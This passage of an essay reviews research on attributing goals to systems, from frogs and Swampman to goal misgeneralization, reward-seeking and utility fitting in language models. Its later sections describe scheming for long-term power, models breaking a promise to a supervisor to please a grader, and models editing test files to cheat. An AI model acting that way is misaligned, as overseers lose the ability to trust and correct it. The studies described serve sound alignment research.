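The extra assumption is needed because only one success matters. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding immediately and entering room X, and otherwise enters room Y. It cannot tell the rooms apart, and another success would require pressing button A in room X or button B in room Y. The agent should press B, because if it is in room X it has already succeeded. It therefore behaves as if it were certain of being in room Y, so someone who inferred its beliefs from its behaviour would greatly overestimate the 10% probability it assigns to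 being there.

Limits on memory can change the connection with deterministic behaviour as well. McGregor and colleagues use the absent-minded driver, who passes two identical exits and can't remember whether he has passed one already. Suppose taking the first exit means failure, taking the second means success, and driving past both gives a 1/4 chance of success. If he drives past each exit with probability p, his chance of success is

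p(1 − p) + p²/4.

Always leaving gives 0 and always driving on gives 1/4, but driving on with probability p = 2/3 gives 1/3, the maximum. Random behaviour can thus be uniquely optimal for someone without a memory. The earlier argument that no utility function singles out a 70/30 robot rests on the assumption that the robot can follow any deterministic policy, including one that treats its first and second steps differently.

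McGregor and colleagues call their theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for tests that try to recognize agents from behaviour, and say that Orseau and colleagues' approach would have to overcome it. The theorem rules out any test that checks only whether some goal and some beliefs fit the behaviour. But Orseau and colleagues ask how well a limited or weighted collection of goals predicts behaviour compared with an alternative, and the theorem does not settle that question. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework has no way to tell which attributions are useful, and suspect that the answer involves limits on what a system can compute.

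### Stones that crave cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are odd cases for MacDermott and colleagues' measure. A stone in the corridor cannot move, so if we assume its goal is cheese, it does as well as it can. A mouse in a corridor without cheese also does as well as it can, even if it wanders at random.

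MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores zero for any utility it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest score available, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed toward the cheese. This is true but harmless, because a score of zero means that assuming a goal predicts no better than guessing. Dennett excluded the lectern for the same reason.

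They then imagine a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes, and suggest its score may depend on whether we say its choices affect its utility. But the score is zero in both cases. If both directions lead to the same utility, the soft-maximizing model gives them equal probability whatever the value of β, so it predicts the mouse's choice no better than guessing.

The other objections are harder to answer. A mouse that runs toward cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger. We can test some of these possibilities by offering it a different cheese or a piece of meat, but each experiment leaves finer distinctions untested, and nobody could list them all in advance. If two goals would lead the mouse to act the same way in every situation it will ever meet, we can predict its behavior equally well with either one. The choice between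 them matters if we want to know what the mouse would do in a situation that nobody can safely arrange.

Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, predicting one mouse requires modeling how it predicts the other. Game theory can handle this in small cases, but the computation can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

Looking inside the system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained two types of classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither type did better than chance. They take this as a sign that systems do not encode goals directly, since very different weights can produce the same behaviour. The failure of two types of classifier on small artificial tasks is rather weak evidence for such a general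 conclusion, but it does show that someone can have full access to a system's parts and still fail to find its goal there.

They conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system, and propose observing systems in realistic simulations instead. They do not object to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions.

### Does the choice have to be arbitrary?

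Abel and colleagues make a broader claim in their 2025 paper, that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame. A frame contains four commitments:

- Where the system ends and its surroundings begin. A person's stick might count as part of the person or as part of the environment.
- What counts as the source of an action. A wall that falls down when a wrecking ball hits it did not start the movement itself.
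- Which goals are meaningful.
- Which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of a principle for picking out meaningful goals arbitrary, but having to choose a principle doesn't make all of them equally good. They leave open which ways of choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest that Dennett's approach could supply one by favouring frames that predict or explain well. If that is a good reason to prefer one frame to another, the choice between them isn't arbitrary.

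Their example of a broken thermostat, whose output is always "set the temperature to 20°", shows how we can justify preferring one frame to another. Suppose we compare it with a working thermostat in a room that is too cold half the time and too warm half the time, and treat each output as a choice between heating and not heating. In one frame, utility depends on correcting the temperature, and the working thermostat scores 1 bit per decision while the broken one scores 0. In the other, utility depends only on the output itself and the scores are reversed, so neither frame looks better yet.

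If we assume that a working thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20°, we can predict what it will do when someone opens a window, although we could also predict this from a short mechanical rule. Assuming that a broken thermostat has a goal adds no predictions, because we can predict its behavior just as well by knowing that its output never changes.

How much it helps to assume a goal still depends on who is predicting. An engineer with a circuit diagram may gain nothing by assuming that the thermostat wants a warm room, while a tenant who has never seen inside one may find that assumption the easiest way to remember what the dial does. Dennett would accept this, and for a thermostat the difference matters little. To predict a person the engineer's way, someone would have to trace light from a flying brick to the eye and then signals through the nerves. It is enough to assume that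 people don't want to be hit and will duck.

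## A frog, a game-playing agent and the history that shaped them

How much it helps to assume a system has a goal depends on the observer, but its past is the same for every observer. This suggests another restriction on targets, that a system's target must be whatever its selection history favoured it for. A selection history is the evolutionary, learning or training process that produced the system.

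### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but most people would say it is for pumping. Selected-effect theories of function explain why. Hearts that pumped well helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which is why we have hearts today, and the noise contributed nothing.

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright linked a thing's function to the reason it is there, and Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the idea. Millikan looks for an item's function in its history rather than in its present properties or dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives Neander's definition for the parts of organisms. A part's function is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that both helped the organism's ancestors and their relatives to reproduce and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind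 the part.

A part can therefore fail to perform its function. For example, a damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete the hormone melatonin still has the function of secreting it. A system cannot fail in this way to reach a target built after the fact, because the target is chosen to fit what the system did.

The rock at the foot of the hill has no such function, because earlier rocks did not help produce today's rocks by lying at the foot of hills. Someone may have built the twitching robot to twitch, but nobody selected it over other robots for twitching left, right, right. People can invent selection histories, as Gould and Lewontin complained, but these histories are claims about what happened to a species' ancestors, and they can be wrong.

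The theory has to specify which part of the past counts. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but penguins can't fly, so in some versions only recent selection counts. The philosophers David Papineau and Fred Dretske also allow that learning, and not just genetic selection, can give a state its function.

A rival account leaves out history and counts any causal role that a part plays in a complex system as a function. According to *Rethinking Biological Functions*, this makes generating pressure waves a function of the heart too. The rival account therefore does much less to limit what an observer can call a target.

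### Flies, food or moving dots

A frog flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond, such things are often edible insects, so the habit feeds the frog. Selection surely shaped this habit, but we can describe its target in at least three ways.

| Proposed target | Frog snaps at a rolling black pellet | Frog snaps at a small edible beetle |
|---|---|---|
| Small, dark, moving things | Success | Success |
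| Flies | Mistake | Mistake |
| Food | Mistake | Success |

Millikan argues that the frog's signal represents food. In her theory, a signal passes from a producer, here the frog's visual system, to a consumer, here the prey-catching system that moves the tongue. What the signal represents depends on what the prey-catching system did in the past that led selection to preserve it, and on what had to be true for the signal to help it do this. The system fed the frog's ancestors, and it could do so only if there was food where they aimed. The signal can represent food even if it is often wrong. Similarly, the splash a beaver makes with its tail to warn others represents danger even if there are many false alarms, because diving for cover helps only when there is danger.

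Neander argues that natural selection favoured the frog's visual system for responding to small, dark, moving things. It cannot have favoured the system for responding to nutrition, because the system cannot detect whether a speck is nutritious. On this view, a healthy frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake, but a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, may mistakenly attack an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

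Neander argued that Millikan's theory makes the target too specific. An infected fly did not help ancestral frogs, nor did a fly with a crow beside it, so on Millikan's theory the signal should represent uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan replied that the signal could represent this only if the frog's visual system were sensitive to signs of infection and crows, which it is not. This reply brings her closer to Neander, because it makes the target depend partly on what the frog can detect.

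The philosopher Paul Pietroski attacked Millikan's theory with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation allows some kimu to see red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that the signal red triggers in a kimu's brain therefore represents a direction with fewer snorf. Pietroski objects that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join the crowd.

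Avoiding snorf explains why there are so many kimu that climb hills. But to predict where a kimu will go next, it is better to assume that it wants to see red.

### Properties that always occur together

Jerry Fodor raised a more general objection. Suppose all the flies around a pond are small, dark and moving, and nothing else there is. A frog that benefits from snapping at flies benefits just as much from snapping at small, dark, moving things. The frog's history fits both descriptions equally well, as a run of twenty heads fits both "heads" and "teads".

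A related problem arises even if the properties sometimes occur separately. Neander imagined antelopes with altered haemoglobin that takes up more oxygen. This lets them move to higher ground, where they find better pasture and become healthier. Selection favours the new haemoglobin for this whole chain of effects, so any of them could be its function.

Neander and Millikan can both answer Fodor because they rely on more than the correlation. Neander also considers what the visual system can respond to, and Millikan considers what the prey-catching system needs. But they reach different answers, and other philosophers have proposed still others, including small, dark, moving food (Nicholas Agar) and flies (Manolo Martínez). According to Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that none of the earlier solutions is convincing.

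Dennett sees no need for a single answer in such cases. That seems right for frogs. If we know that frogs will snap at pellets and that snapping at insects fed their ancestors, it is hard to see what else we would learn by choosing one target.

### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an accident in which colliding particles happen to form an exact copy of him. This copy, Swampman, has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On a selected-effect theory, his eyes are not for seeing, and he has no beliefs or desires. Yet he would talk just as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends and family would not notice the difference.

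Millikan and Neander reply that our intuition about Swampman is mistaken. In 1700, people could easily have imagined water that was not H₂O, but such water is impossible, because water is H₂O. If having desires likewise depends on having the right history, a Swampman with desires only seems possible. Papineau replies that the theory describes what desires are in the actual world, so an imaginary creature cannot refute it. Another option is to drop history from the definition of a function. The philosopher Bence Nanay proposed roughly that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness.

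These replies may work for a theory of what desires are, but they are less convincing on whether Swampman steers toward anything. If he reaches for a cup of coffee and someone moves it, he will reach for it again. He would pass Flint's test of recovering from disturbances and Dennett's test of being easier to predict if we assume a goal. An observer who insisted that he had no targets because he had no history would predict him badly.

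### What training rewards and what the trained system pursues

Training a neural network is also a kind of selection. A learning algorithm searches through possible settings of the network's parameters for ones that improve the network's score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) warns against assuming that the trained network tries to maximize the same score.

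"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. This excludes Filan's bottle cap, which does not search for anything.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three objectives, which we can compare using their example of a system that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red.

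| Name | Meaning | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Base objective | The score used in training | Reach a door |
| Mesa-objective | The score that the trained system uses in its own search, if it has one | Reach a door, or reach something red |
| Behavioural objective | The objective that an observer would infer from its behaviour | Either of these, while all doors are red |

A system that seeks doors and a system that seeks red things do equally well in training. They behave differently only in a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

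Hubinger and colleagues accept that even bricks and bottle caps arguably have a behavioural objective, but they call this objective, the indicator function described earlier, neither interesting nor useful. Requiring an internal search excludes such objectives. It also excludes plants, which they describe as following rules that evolution selected in advance, so Flint's growing tree would not be an optimizer. They also say it is unclear whether an internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

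Once training has finished, the base objective no longer affects what the network does. If an accident like Swampman's produced a second network with the same parameters, it would behave the same way. The training history is therefore evidence about the network's target, but the target depends on the network as it is now. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people do not usually care how common their genes are, and some choose not to have children.

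### An agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

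They then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It often picked up the coin by accident on the way, so we cannot infer its target from its success rate alone. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. That small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

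Langosco and colleagues admit that other objectives could also explain the agent's behaviour, such as heading for the wall rather than simply moving right. To test this, they made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and is used to train the part that chooses moves. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The estimate peaked when the agent was touching the wall, but the agent then went straight through it. The same training thus produced two components with different apparent targets, neither of which was the coin.

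In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Its training had rewarded yellow things and lines equally, so this is close to Fodor's case. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. The rewards can't explain that preference, which presumably arose because this kind of network learns colours more readily than shapes.

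Varying the training helps separate the possible targets. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much more likely to pursue the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. Each change removes a particular coincidence, so developers have to think of it first.

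### Is reward the target?

A network might also learn to pursue the reward itself, but training with reward does not automatically create that goal. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its habits of recognizing rubbish and picking it up. Reinforcement learning textbooks often describe an agent's task as maximizing reward, which can suggest that a trained agent wants reward. In Turner's view, this confuses the means of training an agent with the agent's goal.

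Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He argues that training's selection for high reward doesn't show that it will produce such agents, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that care mainly about it.

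Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner pointed out that real agents do not meet the theorems' conditions. If people met them, anyone whose brain would find cocaine extremely rewarding would end up travelling across the world to get it. Most people never try cocaine, so their brains never learn to pursue it.

Others thought Turner's conclusion too broad. The question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, posted in response, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some algorithms plan how to get the most reward. Turner accepted that reward is the target for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximizer, and later added a note restricting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. But as Hubinger and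 colleagues had explained, training can produce a network that does its own planning, and it might plan for reward.

Turner also admitted that he had not analysed agents that begin as language models. Their pretraining text usually discusses reward, so they may already have representations of reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. His argument still shows that selecting for reward is not enough to make reward the target. By the same reasoning, it is not enough to make the task the target either, because reward and task success occur together in training.

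### Different motivations with the same training record

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) tried to work out which motivations training favours. In their model, a motivation to seek X makes an AI system more likely to take actions that it believes will lead to X. Training strengthens the motivation to the extent that those actions increase the motivation's influence over the system's later behaviour. If reward alone determines this influence, training can favour three kinds of motivation equally.

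| Motivation | Why it does well in training | What to expect in use |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward, or something closely tied to it | It aims at what gives it influence | Probably still does what would be rewarded |
| Scheming, or seeking influence for the sake of some later goal | Earning reward preserves its influence until it can act | Tries to gain long-term power |
| A mixture of narrow goals and habits | Each part earns reward in its own situations | Depends on the mixture |

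The motivation the developers intended may do less well if the reward is flawed. For example, a coding system can earn more by passing faulty tests as well as correct ones. Mallen and Shlegeris still think the intended motivation could survive, because developers are unlikely to train systems until they earn the highest possible reward.

Choosing between these motivations requires assumptions about what networks learn most easily. Reward-seeking may be quicker to compute than scheming, which involves working out why reward is useful for a distant goal. But there are many more possible distant goals, and nearly all of them would give a system a reason to scheme. It is unclear how to weigh these considerations.

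Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their definition of a motivation can fit any behaviour, since we can always say that a system seeks to do exactly what it does in each situation. They compare this to using an indicator function. They find the flexibility useful because it lets them describe goals and mere habits in the same terms. But because the definition rules out no behaviour, the model's predictions have to come from its assumptions about what leads to influence and what networks learn easily.

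They also warn that the order of events in training may matter. If developers catch a system cheating early, it might never try a subtler cheat that would have earned more. A follow-up from May 2026, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out how systems may change their motivations by reflecting on them.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

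In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, published in July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI designed an experiment to separate some of these motivations. They tested whether language models do what their developers want or what the models expect the grader to reward. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. Both motivations lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs about the grader.

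Researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented articles, memos and transcripts. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty, while the documents for the other swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it could finish its coding task only with that tool.

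| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The swap was needed because models may infer one party's wishes from another's. In a preliminary test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read invented documents about a European law on coding style, concluded that the leaders must agree with the law, and followed it. When the grader and the leaders want opposite things, a model cannot please both. The late version mostly kept its promise when the leaders supposedly wanted the task finished and the grader wanted honesty, so in Turner's terms it gave up the task for the reward.

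Højmark and colleagues repeated the comparison with harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference as training went on, though the trend was clear on some sets and weak or uncertain on others. When they set users, company leaders and the invented law against each other, the results changed much less over training, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

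They also tested models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the test files. When the grader's supposed preference was reversed, OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b changed how often it used a certain style by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the change rose from 2 points in the original to 15 in the cheating version.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and company leaders, and tried to recover each target. They succeeded for the grader and the leaders, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The evidence about how the tendency grows comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and training a model on invented documents may change more than its beliefs.

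The same training record is compatible with several targets, including helping users, passing tests and pleasing the grader, because all three usually went together. It gives much less support to a target unrelated to o3's rewards, such as a sequence of quotation marks that an observer chooses afterwards. The experiment narrows the possibilities further, but it doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that schemes to protect some other goal. To distinguish them, someone would have to convince the model that the grader's approval no longer affects the other goal, then see whether it still tries to please the grader.

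## Language models and the utilities fitted to their choices

Højmark and colleagues began with a few possible targets and designed an experiment to tell them apart. Other researchers, with no target in mind, ask a language model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then look for a utility function that fits its choices. This seems to build the target after the fact.

### Five hundred outcomes

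In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) listed 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented each pair in both orders.

Models often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so an ordinary ranking would not fit. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a random utility model, in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

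Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. If x's mean is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Random answers would make a quarter of all triples of outcomes circular, but for the largest models fewer than 1% were. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fitting, and the predictions were more accurate for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

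They also tested lotteries. The fitted utilities measure how far apart two outcomes are, as well as which ranks higher, based on how reliably a model picks one over the other. If the model maximizes expected utility, a lottery with an even chance of two outcomes with utilities of 0 and 1 should have a utility of 0.5. The fitting doesn't guarantee this, because the lottery's utility comes from separate choices. The gap between the fitted and expected utilities of lotteries shrank as models became more capable, even when a model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with an election.

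Finally, they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 37% for the small Llama 3.1 8B.

These models date from 2024 or earlier. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer ones, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Many of the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, so a preference for larger numbers may explain part of this accuracy, but the average for political policies was still 92.1%.

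### Why the fit could have failed

The random utility model has a mean and a variance for each of the 500 outcomes, so it has only 1,000 parameters, while the outcomes form 124,750 pairs. An indicator function would need a separate entry for every pair, and a constant utility function would predict held-out choices no better than chance.

Mazeika and colleagues also fixed the descriptions of the outcomes in advance. A kayak counts as the same outcome whatever it is compared with, so nobody can remove a circle of preferences by splitting the kayak into several options, as we did with Herb's shares. The fitted utilities are therefore a finding about how these models compare described outcomes.

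It is less clear whose preferences they are. Mazeika and colleagues also told a model to answer as various American politicians and compared the utilities fitted to its answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. One model can thus produce quite different sets of preferences on request. The preferences it expresses without such a request may be its own, or they may belong to the helpful assistant that its developers trained it to play.

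Different ways of asking can also give different answers. GPT-4o's utilities imply that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly, but they treat its pairwise choices as more revealing. That would be easier to accept if those choices also predicted what the model does when it is not comparing outcomes.

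### Always answering A

When GPT-4o has no clear preference between two outcomes, it tends to answer "A" whichever outcome is labeled "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the outcomes, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent. They argue that models use this answer to express indifference, because averaging makes the utilities fit held-out choices better. But averaging would also improve the fit if position biased every answer toward "A", since reversing the order would cancel the bias.

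This decision affects how coherent a model looks. If a model always answers "A" and sees each pair once in a random order, a quarter of all triples will be circular. If we average over both orders instead, every pair is a tie and no triples are circular.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, count such circular preferences as incoherent whatever their cause. They tested 20 models, up to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that circular preferences among questions to answer became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Leaving out six models with a strong position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60. For work tasks from various occupations, the correlation among the 13 models without a strong bias was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Coherence may therefore appear to grow with capability partly because weaker models tend to choose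 options by their position.

Wording seems to matter less, at least in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two models that Mazeika and colleagues checked. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and placed the questions inside long software logs. Each model's utilities remained highly correlated across these versions.

Models appear less consistent when asked for numbers. If a model judges that someone would pay $30 for one bag and $20 for another, it should also judge that she would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested relations like this one in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarizes the models' answers. The models were judging another person's preferences, so this does not contradict the earlier results,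 but it suggests that a model can make consistent choices without giving consistent amounts.

### Language models go shopping

Economists avoid this problem by asking the model to divide a budget and testing whether its purchases are consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews the results. In 2023, Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, other people's payoffs and food. Its average score on Afriat's consistency index was above 0.997 in each area, higher than people score in comparable experiments.

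Later results are more mixed. Consistency falls substantially when researchers tell a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert. Tak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. According to Andrews, they found widespread violations, but substantially better results for models that reasoned longer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes models that look rational in some narrow areas and fragile in others.

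Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each set of questions and testing consistency only within that role. This is sensible, since an economist and a biotechnologist may want different things. But it is also fine individuation, applied to the chooser instead of the options. If we treat every conversation as a different chooser, answers from different conversations can never conflict.

GPT-3.5's high score is also less impressive because each test involved only two goods and fairly few budgets. Andrews suggests that richer settings may be more demanding. More purchases would make the test harder to pass, but more goods can make it easier. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that for a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible behaviour that satisfies GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows.

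We can see this by extending the tea and coffee example to 20 goods. On the first occasion ten of them cost 1 and ten cost 2, and on the second the prices are reversed. A shopper who divides her money evenly buys more of the cheap goods, whose prices then double. On the second occasion her first bundle would cost 25% more than her budget, so she cannot afford it and the two purchases cannot conflict. If every way of dividing the budget is equally likely, a random shopper violates GARP about once in 240 attempts, compared with once in nine for two goods.

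Models with consistent preferences can still prefer different things. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that all the models it tested preferred more to less and had highly transitive preferences, but differed enough in their attitudes to risk that they would choose different investments. Andrews proposes training models to satisfy the axioms. If developers did this, a model's consistency would show that the training had worked, and would be even weaker evidence that the model had goals of its own.

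### From choosing to acting

In most of these experiments, models only say what they would choose. Wang and colleagues made each model start on the task it had picked. For instance, a model could convert either 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius, or write either 4 or 8 metaphors. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones requiring the same amount of text, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

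Wang and colleagues also let the models write about anything they liked, and used the results to generate questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model strongly preferred these questions to real ones from the website Quora. Wang and colleagues derived this target from the models' own behaviour but tested it on new choices, so it could have failed. The preference may partly reflect writing quality, because the models also preferred well-written questions, and questions generated by a language model may be better written than those on Quora.

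If a model has to do the task it chooses, its choice is more than a statement, but it is unclear what the model loses by doing a task it ranks low.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models then compared the two pieces of work without knowing which was which.

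| Version of the prompt | Compared with | How often its work won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to try hard | No such urging | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Sponsor funds something harmful | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, even with 8,400 comparisons. Larger differences in utility did not change this, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models could do better work, since they did so when the prompt urged them to try hard.

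A model might ignore the sponsor because it does not believe the competition is real. Its work got worse when the causes were harmful, which is evidence against this explanation, although training to avoid harm might produce the same effect without any belief about the sponsor. A model might also try equally hard whatever the reward, as a conscientious translator would. Its preferences could then be real without affecting the quality of its work.

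Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of preferences that affect behaviour elsewhere. The conclusion is well supported for effort on writing tasks, but less so for other behaviour. They cite a study by Slama and colleagues, also from 2026, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the strongest models of the time because of the cost.

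### When the experimenter supplies the goal

Another way to avoid post-hoc targets is to give a model a goal and measure how well it pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure can do this, but it gives a low score both to a system that is not trying and to one that is trying and failing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Their score is

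(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement was slightly wrong. Everitt and colleagues estimated its measuring skill in a separate test, where it only had to find a block's height. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, a model's measuring skill would allow 17.4 cm, and it builds towers of 16.8 cm. Its score is its gain over random divided by the gain its skill would allow, or 1.8/2.4 = 0.75. A model that measured badly could still score 1 if it built towers as tall as its skill allowed.

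Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are dated. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, but did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

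The method assumes that models use more of their ability on the short tests than on the full task. A model that underperformed equally on both would seem less able than it is, and could get a perfect score. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach could in theory handle their example of a cheese-craving stone, which has no relevant abilities. Strictly, though, the stone's score would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

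In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked inside the model. They told GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a fully visible grid. The table shows how many of its moves were optimal, with each figure averaged over the other factor.

| Grid width | Optimal moves | Obstacle density | Optimal moves |
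|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 0 (open) | 100% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 0.2 | 94.5% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 0.4 | 88.9% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 0.6 | 87.3% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 0.8 | 84.4% |
| | | 1 (maze) | 66.6% |

Accuracy also fell steadily with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

A wrong move might mean that the model had stopped pursuing the goal or that it represented the grid incorrectly. To find out which, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to decode the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The network identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been optimal on the decoded map.

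Arghal and colleagues trained the decoder to recover the real grid rather than to explain the moves, which partly answers the worry that an observer can explain any behaviour by inventing suitable beliefs. However, on an open grid two of the four directions often lead toward the goal, so many moves would fit a wrong map by chance. The maps accounted for more moves when the researchers allowed up to ten possible positions for the model and the goal, but some of that gain is automatic, because almost any move fits at least one of so many possibilities.

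They could also predict the model's next move from its internal activity 66% of the time after it had reasoned, compared with 42% before. They could predict its next five moves only about 7% of the time at best. Altering the activity changed the model's moves only when they altered every layer at once, so they have not shown that the model uses the map they decoded to choose its moves.

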